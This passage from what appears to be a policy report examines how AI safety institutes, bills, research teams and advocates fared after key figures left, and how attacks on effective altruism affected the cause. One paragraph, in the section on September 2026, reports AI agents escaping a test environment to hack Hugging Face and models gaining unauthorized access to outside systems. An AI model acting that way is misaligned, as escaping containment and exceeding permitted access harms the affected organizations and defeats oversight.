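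The table leaves out another explanation, which is that most of the leading AI companies are American. A finding by the US AI institute could delay a product in which companies and the White House have a large stake, while British ministers take much less political risk when they fund testing that exposes problems. This alone might explain why Trump's advisers wanted tighter control of the institute and its reports than Burnham's government has sought over UK AISI.

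Two cases are too few to distinguish between this many explanations. The encyclopedia entry *Artificial intelligence safety institute* lists Japan, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Australia and Canada among the members of an international network agreed in 2024, so there are more cases to study. An institute with little money and a friendly government, or with plenty of money and a hostile one, would be especially informative. For now, the comparison gives decent evidence that an institute can survive the loss of its founder and a change of governing party, but much weaker evidence about which protection an institute should have first.

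### Mitt Romney's bill

The case in Congress was different because a proposal lost its sponsor. In April 2024 Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican who had already announced his retirement, joined Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King in proposing federal oversight of the most advanced AI models. The proposal covered only extreme risks from biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. In December 2024 the group, joined by Maggie Hassan, turned it into a bill that would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department.

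The bill had almost no chance of passing in the two weeks that remained, and Romney presumably knew it. Introducing it still made sense as softening up, because it gave any successor a legal text to start from. The bill lapsed on January 3, 2025, when that Congress ended and Romney left the Senate.

Four of the five sponsors of Romney's proposal stayed in the Senate, but the most prominent similar bill in the next Congress came from two senators who had not sponsored it. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing program before releasing them.

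Hawley and Blumenthal published their own plan for licensing advanced AI in September 2023, seven months before Romney's group published its proposal, so they were not simply continuing his work. Mandatory testing stayed on the agenda in Congress because Romney was not its only advocate, and Scott Wiener will bring his own version in January. Romney's design has had no equally prominent champion since he left. A bill's cosponsors evidently don't necessarily take over when its champion leaves, since a senator can cosponsor a bill without planning to spend the next two years on it.

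The Obernolte and Trahan draft comes closer to Romney's choice of department. It would keep the US AI institute in Commerce but move it out of NIST, and would let the institute license the independent organizations that audit AI models. The companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but not follow its recommendations. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because the institute was in Commerce before Romney's group wrote anything.

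### The EU AI Act after Dragoș Tudorache

In Europe, the champion left after the proposal had become law. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, was one of the two co-rapporteurs who negotiated the text of the EU AI Act for the European Parliament. He did not stand in the June 2024 election and left Parliament shortly before the act came into force on August 1. The other, the Italian socialist Brando Benifei, won reelection and went on to help lead Parliament's group for monitoring the act.

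Tudorache's departure had no visible effect on the act's timetable. Bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and duties for companies that make general-purpose models followed in August, both on the dates set in the act. The European Commission had already set up an AI Office, with a staff that soon passed 100, to oversee the rules for general-purpose models. Its officials organized the writing of a code of practice on how those companies can comply. This work didn't need a new advocate to continue, because the act gave the Commission duties and deadlines.

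A law can still lose support, as the EU's AI Act did. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, the date would move to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed were late. Companies and some governments had also been pressing for a delay because they thought the act would hold back European industry. The same proposal would have given the AI Office more to supervise, so it was not a general retreat.

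A departed rapporteur can't defend a law against that sort of pressure, but the law is still hard to change. The Commission needed Parliament and the member governments to amend the act before it could postpone the duties, so supporters such as Benifei could argue over every date and ask for something in return. In Washington, by contrast, officials could pause the US AI institute's reports by telling its staff to stop.

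The protection covers only what has become law. In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to win compensation. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it expected no agreement, and did not need a vote in Parliament to do so.

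## What happened when safety advocates left AI companies and research institutes?

Much of the early work on AI risk took place in companies and universities, which can close a safety team or let an institute's contracts expire without a parliamentary vote. Since 2023, several of the best-known groups there have lost their leaders or closed.

Some safety leaders left quietly and others left in protest. A protest can draw more attention to an issue in a week than years of work inside a company, so a departure may help the issue as well as harm it.

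### Three teams at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. The company then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs.

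The Superalignment team had been in trouble for months before its leaders left, though their departure seems to have caused its collapse. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said that it never got close to 20 percent, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Sutskever had voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He never came back to work after Altman returned, though he didn't resign until about six months later. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever played no part in directing the team during that time, and nobody else on it had enough standing to win an argument about computing power.

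One of the sources disagreed about the timing and said the team had faced the shortage from the start. If that is right, even a cofounder on good terms with Altman couldn't get the team what the company had promised.

Weak support from the company's leaders probably caused both the resignations and the closure. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). The resignations may have affected only the timing of the team's closure.

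John Schulman, another OpenAI cofounder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024). Three months later he left for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined. Sutskever started a new company. Altman and the company's president at OpenAI, Greg Brockman, said that safety work would focus on testing the models under development. That left less room for theoretical research on controlling later models, which was the Superalignment team's purpose.

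Holmes suggested in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the researchers might do better inside the company's main research group than in a separate one. They might well have more influence on a model if they worked beside the people building it. But a separate team with a published budget had let outsiders ask whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, and after May 2024 the promised 20 percent no longer had an obvious recipient.

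The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how well the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. He explained in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the company's limits on publishing had become too restrictive for him, that he wanted more independence, and that he had already given executives and the board much of his advice. OpenAI moved the team's economists to its new chief economist and the others to various teams. It gave no reason for the change, according to heise online's *OpenAI dissolves AGI consulting team*.

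Brundage's departure was probably the immediate cause of the team's closure. He was the company's senior adviser on AGI readiness, and the team seems to have been built largely around that job. A colleague who had worked closely with him resigned soon afterward, citing both his departure and the end of the team.

Brundage arranged to hand some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam that promoted the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Altman had announced Achiam's appointment on September 25, 2024. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded that team as well and moved its seven members elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported. Any project that Brundage handed over had therefore lost its second team in less than a year and a half. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and left by August, after the team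 had closed, so his exit can't have caused the closure.

Achiam was one of several people with safety roles who left OpenAI around that time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also lists the head of safety systems, the head of ethics (after less than a year in the job) and a former leader of AI safety teams. It cites a *Wired* report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganization. The chief revenue officer and other business executives left in the same few weeks, as the company prepared to go public, so not all of these exits were necessarily about safety.

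Most members of the three closed teams moved to other jobs at OpenAI, so the company presumably kept much of what they knew. But fewer people there worked on the issue full time, and most of the senior people who could argue for it had left.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding, and it lasted 19 years. Its researchers helped make human extinction an academic subject, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced many readers to the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous. Just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff.

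FHI relied on Bostrom to choose its people, set its direction and protect its researchers from the university's demands, but he was much less interested in managing it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Cotton-Barratt also wrote that Bostrom put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university.

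FHI already had a poor relationship with the Faculty of Philosophy, which it was part of. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals and hired slowly, while FHI wanted to hire quickly from many disciplines and work with companies and nonprofits. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Staff also irritated the faculty, for example by traveling without risk assessments. Sandberg, who worked at FHI almost from the start, admits that they did not put enough effort into university politics.

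In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. FHI's main funder, Open Philanthropy, had given it £13.3 million two years earlier, the largest donation in the faculty's history. Much of that money went unspent because FHI couldn't hire. By mid-2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size.

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email he had written in 1996, which said that Black people were less intelligent than white people and contained a racial slur. He published the email himself with an apology. The university suspended him while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues. Ough's sources say the university also refused to discuss the institute's future with them, because that was a matter for the director. In August the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere. A few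 months later the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024.

Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The timing gives this some support, because the hiring freeze began more than two years before the email came out. The Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, worked on similarly broad questions in a more conventional academic way and outlasted FHI, so FHI might have survived too if it had been easier to manage.

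The case shows that dependence on one person can damage an institute while that person is still in the job. Only Bostrom had the authority to repair relations with the faculty, and for most of 2023 he was not allowed to speak to his own staff. Because he never left, the case doesn't show what happens to an institute after its founder goes.

FHI's largest program, on the governance of AI, survived because its members had moved it out of the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. It became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Toby Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School, where he works on AI governance, and Sandberg joined a new center for research on the long-term future. Stuart Armstrong cofounded a company that is trying to develop safe AI. Others had left much earlier, including Leike, who later worked at OpenAI, and Jade Leung, who was at FHI when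 the governance program started in 2017 and later joined UK AISI.

In the medical subfields that lost a leading scientist, outsiders took over much of the work, but at FHI mostly former staff continued it. Some work did stop. Jan Kulveit wanted to expand a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19, and a donor offered to pay, but the grant would have been too difficult for the university to accept. At a farewell, Ord said that perhaps nothing would replace FHI's kind of organization, and that this might be all right. Sandberg points out that an institute can also last too long, using money and people after it has lost its mission.

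### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, a small nonprofit in Washington, tried to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. Kraus writes in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the last issue of the center's newsletter, that it closed in 2025 after two years for lack of funding. By then its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices. They had also publicly endorsed the bill that Mitt Romney's group introduced in 2024, and had written a model law that included independent checks on advanced AI and a federal oversight body. They finished estimating the cost of that law in their last normal week of work.

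This was softening up in Kingdon's sense, and the center had what keepers often lack, legal text with cost estimates. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, warned that closing would damage its relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to get a hearing. He was appealing for donations at the time, but the research on lobbyists suggests he was right about the center's own contacts.

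The donors who turned the center down may have had good reasons. It had hired too quickly, some of its staff did not suit their jobs, and two members of the founding team left early after disagreements about direction. Its staff compiled internal documents for any successor, which would still have to find its own donors. A little over a year after the center closed, members of both parties in Congress were calling for AI laws.

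### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of why people leave organizations or stay. When an organization is getting worse, its members can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organization loses those who would have complained the loudest. OpenAI's safety teams fit this description fairly well.

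Hirschman also saw that people can leave an organization and still be affected by what it does. A customer who stops buying a bad make of car can forget about the manufacturer, but a researcher who leaves an AI company faces the same danger from its systems as before. People in that position may leave so that they can criticize from outside, which combines exit with voice.

Brundage expected to gain credibility by leaving because, he wrote, people often dismiss warnings about the speed of AI progress as hype when they come from the industry. He also accepted that he would lose access to some information about the most advanced systems. Inside knowledge goes out of date quickly in this field, so a former insider's account is most useful soon after they leave.

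Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement with a clause that barred them from criticizing the company or mentioning the clause itself. The company could take back their shares if they broke the agreement. After *Vox* revealed this, Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was fixing it. Agreements like this make a polite farewell hard to interpret. Sutskever wrote on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike at first posted only that he had resigned, and gave his reasons two days later.

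A writer in Lawfare argued that Sutskever and Leike's departures were evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to the problem they considered most important. Otherwise, the writer reasoned, they would not have given up perhaps the best chance to work on it. The argument is less convincing because Leike was soon doing similar research at a rival. It applies better to somebody who leaves the industry altogether.

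### Four public resignations

Jacob Coxon left the industry altogether. On September 8, 2026, the 27-year-old researcher announced on X that he was quitting Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026) discussed his resignation alongside several earlier ones in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

| Who left | When and where | Position | Views of the announcement on X |
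|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Pioneer of neural networks | No comparable figure |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-leader of Superalignment | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Led research on safeguards | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Researcher, there for four months | More than 100 million within days |

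Coxon was the least senior of the four and had the largest audience, at least 16 times Leike's. Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI, and put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent.

View counts are only a rough measure of reach, because X can count the same person more than once and counts people who scroll past. Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, a figure that is probably too high. View counts also don't show whether anyone changed a policy or how long people paid attention. Hinton's departure did not involve a viral post, yet three years later Senator Bernie Sanders chose him as one of the experts for a private briefing of senators, according to Stan (2026)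 in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

### What had changed by September 2026

When Hinton left Google, ChatGPT was five months old and he had to ask people to imagine the danger. By September 2026 there were recent examples. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code and AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. In Kingdon's terms, these were focusing events, and their causes were fairly clear.

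In Congress, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned. Hajdari, in *'A gamble with our lives'*, describes it as a permanent ban on developing superintelligent AI, with a pause on other advanced development until a new regulator sets safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan had introduced a much milder bill, which would have NIST monitor how companies use AI to do AI research.

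The public had turned against the AI industry for reasons other than the risk of human extinction. Polls showed majority opposition to data centers emerging in February and March 2026, and by September 77 percent of respondents in one survey were worried about higher electricity rates. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both moved to pause or restrict data center construction. Politicians could therefore criticize AI companies with little political risk.

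Coxon's colleagues also agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent, and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow AI development deliberately. These people used voice without exit. They made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy employee, and Anthropic still employed them afterward.

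### What Congress did next

Members of Congress responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were necessary, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of racing blindly, and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to act "with urgency". President Trump largely brushed off the concerns, according to WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks as Trump largely brushes off concerns* (2026).

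On September 30, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley held a hearing. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed mandatory testing of advanced models a year earlier. Coxon testified on October 5, but to the New York City Council, which has little power over how companies train AI models. Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how large the risk was.

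The statements and the hearing opened an agenda window, in Herweg's terms, but on December 3 Scott Wiener was still urging Congress to act.

### The window or the messenger?

Kingdon's theory predicts that the effect of a warning depends heavily on when somebody gives it. The closest comparison is between Sharma and Coxon, who both left Anthropic in 2026. Sharma held the more senior post, but Coxon's announcement got roughly 100 times as many views. The hacking incidents and most of the backlash against data centers came in the seven months between their departures.

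The messages differed, though. Sharma warned in a letter that "the world is in peril" from several crises at once, of which AI was only one. Leike mostly complained that one company put products ahead of safety, although Lichtenberg calls his posts nearly identical to Coxon's. Coxon said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This claim is simpler and more frightening, and it might have spread further in any year.

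Coxon's own position probably helped as well. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from exaggerating the power of the company's products. He made this point himself in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He was also an unknown researcher at the company with the best reputation for safety.

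Luck may have mattered too. Lichtenberg draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts happened to share a post first, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. If chance decided which resignation spread widely, the view counts are weak evidence about the window or the messenger. Earlier resignations may also have helped Coxon by making the idea familiar over several years.

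The response in Congress is better evidence for Kingdon. Coxon did not propose a bill, although he suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might eventually be necessary. Sanders, Lieu and Hawley already had proposals and used the attention to promote them. If an equally alarming post had appeared in 2023, far fewer proposals would have been ready. But Kingdon also thought that somebody has to join the streams, so the case doesn't show that individuals are unimportant. It suggests that one person can draw attention to a problem while others supply a solution, and that drawing attention may take only a few days of work while developing a solution takes years.

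Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, testified at Hawley's hearing. He told the senators that he had resigned partly because he had lost confidence in the company and partly to speak more freely (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He had since built the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. By the time the subcommittee wanted an explanation of how companies plan to automate their own research, he had been working on one for two years.

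## How does a leading advocate's reputation affect the issue?

Within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, opponents of AI regulation were searching his past for links to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and careful reasoning to decide how their money and careers can do the most good. Its members have worked on poverty, animal welfare, pandemics and AI, and they supplied much of the early money for research on AI risk. People's opinions of the movement and its best-known figures can therefore affect how they judge a warning about AI.

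Reputational spillover occurs when something people learn about one person changes what they think of a cause or of others who work on it. It can help or harm the cause.

### How reputation spreads from a person to a cause

Most people can't check a technical claim about AI, so they judge it partly by who makes it. The psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss showed this effect in 1951 with articles on four topics, including whether a practical atomic submarine could be built yet. They told some Yale students that the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across the four topics, a net 23 percent of opinions moved toward the article's conclusion when students were given a trusted source, compared with under 7 percent for a distrusted one.

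Four weeks later that difference had disappeared, apparently because the students remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the source. Hovland and Herbert Kelman found in 1953 that reminding people of the source brought the difference back. Later researchers could reproduce the fading only under certain conditions. Still, the result suggests why opponents of a cause might keep naming its most disgraced supporter.

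A cause usually has many supporters, and opponents can choose which of them to treat as its representative. They tend to pick someone the audience already recognizes and dislikes. They can then extend the attack to other people by pointing to their funding and past jobs. If two groups have the same donor, or a campaigner used to work for a company with a stake in the outcome, it is reasonable to ask how independent they are.

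### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and by 2022 he was probably the most famous effective altruist in the world. He said he had gone into finance to earn money to give away. In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to spend at least $100 million that year on improving humanity's long-term prospects, including by reducing risks from AI and pandemics. By September it had committed about $160 million. Bankman-Fried's brother ran a group that lobbied Congress to fund pandemic prevention. A political committee that Bankman-Fried financed spent more than $10 million supporting a congressional candidate in Oregon who campaigned on pandemic prevention and lost the primary.

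FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, after customers tried to withdraw deposits that it no longer had. Bankman-Fried had used billions of dollars of their money to support his trading firm and for other purposes. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

The Future Fund's staff resigned as FTX was collapsing and wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of the grants it had promised. FTX's creditors could also try to reclaim money that groups had already received. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's main organizations, agreed to pay back about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

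This financial damage was separate from any damage to reputation. The groups would have lost the money even if the public had never heard of them, and several lost it at the same time because they had the same donor. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a 2023 post on a forum for effective altruists, includes reports from people who raised money for related organizations. By far the biggest effect they saw was the end of the FTX Foundation's giving. A couple of significant donors became more cautious about funding movement-building, but a few others gave more to fill the gap.

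FTX also invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, and its bankruptcy managers sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors. Nothing suggests that Anthropic knew about the fraud, but critics can truthfully say that Bankman-Fried was one of its largest early investors.

### What the surveys found

The forum post also brings together surveys of several audiences, most of them by the research group Rethink Priorities.

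| Audience | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| University students, roughly 1,200 in all | November 2022 to February 2023 | 13 of the 233 who had encountered effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried |
| General public in the United States | Before and after the collapse | About 99 percent of those aware of effective altruism did not mention FTX |
| Organizers of university groups | May 2023 | Average worry about their group's image was 3.8 out of 10; two mentioned FTX, and neither had seen any effect |
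| Effective altruists | December 2022 | Over 30 percent had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders |

The student survey took place while the scandal was in the news. It asked students what they thought effective altruism meant, and where and when they had first heard of it. Nobody prompted them to mention FTX, and only 5.6 percent of those who had encountered the movement did so, even indirectly. Given sampling error alone, the true figure could be roughly 3 to 9 percent, which is still small.

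More seriously, neither question asked for an opinion. A student who thought less of effective altruism because of FTX might still have answered by defining the term and naming the friend who first explained it. One reader of the post suggested asking people directly whether they had concerns about the movement, and pointed out that Bankman-Fried's trial, and the publicity it would bring, was still to come.

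The results for the public somewhat support that criticism. People who knew about both FTX and effective altruism rated the movement about 1.5 standard deviations lower than people who knew only about effective altruism. That is a very large gap, but the estimate was highly uncertain. People who follow financial scandals might have disliked the movement anyway.

Average satisfaction among the movement's own members fell by between half a point and one point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5. Of the 951 people who gave ratings for both before and after the collapse, 43 percent gave a lower rating afterward and 4 percent a higher one. About half of the respondents said the crisis had given them concerns about the leaders of the movement's central organizations, and about as many said it had given them concerns about the movement's culture. A larger data collection later in 2023 found a clear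 decline on several other measures too.

The FTX scandal seems to have done little harm to effective altruism's reputation among people who barely knew the movement, but considerable harm among those who knew it well. A keeper of a risk issue relies mostly on the second group, since staff, donors and specialist officials all follow the field closely. The surveys' compilers had heard that effective altruists in policy jobs were unusually alarmed by FTX, and one compiler guessed that these people overestimated how much outsiders cared. None of the surveys gives separate figures for legislators or their staff, so they can't show whether that guess is right.

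They also measured the image of effective altruism, which is different from support for action on AI. A person can dislike the movement and still want the government to test AI models.

### Dario Amodei as the face of "doomerism"

In September 2026 a memo about effective altruism by an outside political adviser to President Trump began circulating in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes the memo as part of an effort to make Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the face of AI "doomerism", a hostile word for the belief that AI may well destroy humanity.

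The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The memo also covered abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without directly tying Amodei to any of them. It also mentioned Bankman-Fried, who had no obvious connection to those subjects. Nearly four years after FTX collapsed, his name was still useful for discrediting other people.

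Amodei has insisted in interviews that he is not a member of the effective altruism movement. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

The memo's author listed Amodei among the people who built the effective altruism movement, which overstates his part. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started one of its first organizations at Oxford in 2009, twelve years before Anthropic existed. But the company has close ties to effective altruists. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to run Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of the movement's causes, and later joined Anthropic. These ties don't contradict Anthropic's statements that it doesn't identify with the movement, but the statements probably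 won't persuade anyone who already distrusts the company.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had also called for slowing AI development that month, but Trump's allies concentrated on Amodei. According to Curi and Caputo's sources, they did so because his politics and focus on safety made him an easy foil. He had also fallen out with the administration earlier in the year. Months before the memo, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and the president because Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump.

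Some of the criticism came from outside Trump's circle. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe "is crazy. And it's dangerous." Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that Joe Lonsdale, a cofounder of the software company Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI wanted could give a few companies too much power over public policy. Lonsdale also praised Anthropic's performance and said he was proud to back it. His objection deserves some weight because he would presumably profit if regulation protected Anthropic from competitors. The donor's financial interest is harder to judge without knowing which company the donor had invested in.

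The memo was meant for Trump, so a survey of students can reveal little about this kind of damage. If one person can block a policy, an advocate's reputation with that person may matter more than their reputation with everyone else. Trump still agreed to a voluntary pact with the leading AI companies that month, so the attack on Amodei did not prevent all action.

### Jacob Coxon's past

Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career as a researcher trying to build artificial general intelligence, made the most detailed case against Coxon. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he argues that Coxon was a committed campaigner long before he worked on advanced AI. He writes that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change how politics works, which had reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds.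 The next year Coxon reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. That figure comes from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, and Goertzel himself calls the exact amount "online gossip".

Goertzel infers from these links that Coxon took jobs at AI companies to change them from within, then resigned at a well-chosen moment with the help of a practiced network. He cites 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that had long encouraged effective altruists to work at such companies. But someone who sincerely took that advice would have the same career as someone following a plan to create a scandal. Goertzel cites no message or witness showing that anyone helped plan the resignation, and he accepts that Coxon's fear of AI "seems heartfelt".

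If the scholarship is real, he may have held these views for years, so listeners who pictured an ordinary programmer shocked by what he saw at work should give less weight to his change of heart. The scholarship matters much less to his main claim, that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Other people at Anthropic could confirm or deny that, and *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his former colleague Evan Hubinger publicly called him correct.

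Coxon defended himself by pointing to the Anthropic shares he had given up. He also told Axios that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later, but that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. Someone trying to cause the company as much trouble as possible would be unlikely to volunteer that.

### Who pays for the warnings?

Critics soon moved from Coxon to the organizations that warn about AI risk. Kevin Bass, a commentator on X, urged Congress to investigate what he called the "Anthropic Network". Bass (2026) wrote that Good Ventures owned Anthropic shares worth more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and that these shares made up most of its portfolio. He claimed that METR, which tests advanced AI models, depends on the same money, and so does the Tarbell Center, which trains and funds journalists who cover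 AI. Amodei had just proposed METR as an independent evaluator of Anthropic's models.

Other outlets made similar claims. Crozier (2026) also focused on funding in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Wang (2026) alleged, in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a "premeditated effort" by political committees, philanthropies and nonprofits to win public support for slowing AI. The evidence for these claims varies a lot.

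| Subject | Link | What critics infer from it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Gave $1 million to a political committee that favors AI safeguards | His warnings are a way to get rules that suit Anthropic |
| Public First Action | Substantial funding from Anthropic | It works for the company's interests |
| METR | Bass says it relies on funders who own Anthropic shares | It can't judge Anthropic's models fairly |
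| Tarbell Center | Bass says it has the same funders as METR | Its journalists exaggerate the danger |
| Coxon | Reported scholarship from Good Ventures | A network planned his resignation |

The clearest case is the donation reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). American law requires such committees to disclose their donors. Amodei spends money to promote regulation, which he also advocates openly in speeches and essays, but the donation doesn't show whether he wants regulation for safety, profit or both.

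Bass went much further and wrote that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". METR's stated policy, at least until 2025, was to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it accepted free model access and computing credits. A donor's shares in Anthropic are also different from a salary, but they can still create a conflict of interest because the donor would lose money if an unfavorable report damaged Anthropic. An evaluator should disclose that conflict.

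Bass's theory seems hard to refute because he could explain either verdict from METR. He could say that METR approved a model to protect its donors' shares, or that it called a model dangerous to stir up fear, which in his account helps Anthropic by making its products sound powerful. A better test would be to compare METR's judgments of Anthropic's models with its judgments of similar models from other companies, or to have a group with unrelated funding repeat METR's tests.

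Shared funding matters most when people count warnings. In an invented example, a listener thinks a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. An honest evaluator would warn 90 percent of the time if the model were dangerous and 30 percent of the time if it were safe.

- One warning should raise the listener's estimate from 20 to 43 percent.
- A second warning from an evaluator that works independently should raise it to 69 percent.
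- If the second evaluator always repeats the first one's conclusion, its warning adds nothing, and the estimate stays at 43 percent.
- If both would issue a warning whatever they found, the estimate should stay at 20 percent.

Evidence that groups share funders partly supports the third case, because people with the same backers may hire from the same circles and make the same mistakes. Proving the fourth would require evidence that the money changes what the groups conclude. Neither Bass nor Goertzel provides it, though critics often write as if shared funding were proof enough.

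Wang's charge of coordination has a similar weakness. Campaigners on almost any issue coordinate, and Kingdon regarded building support in advance as part of a policy entrepreneur's work. Coordination becomes deceptive if groups hide their common funding or present a shared message as several independent discoveries.

### The accusers' backers

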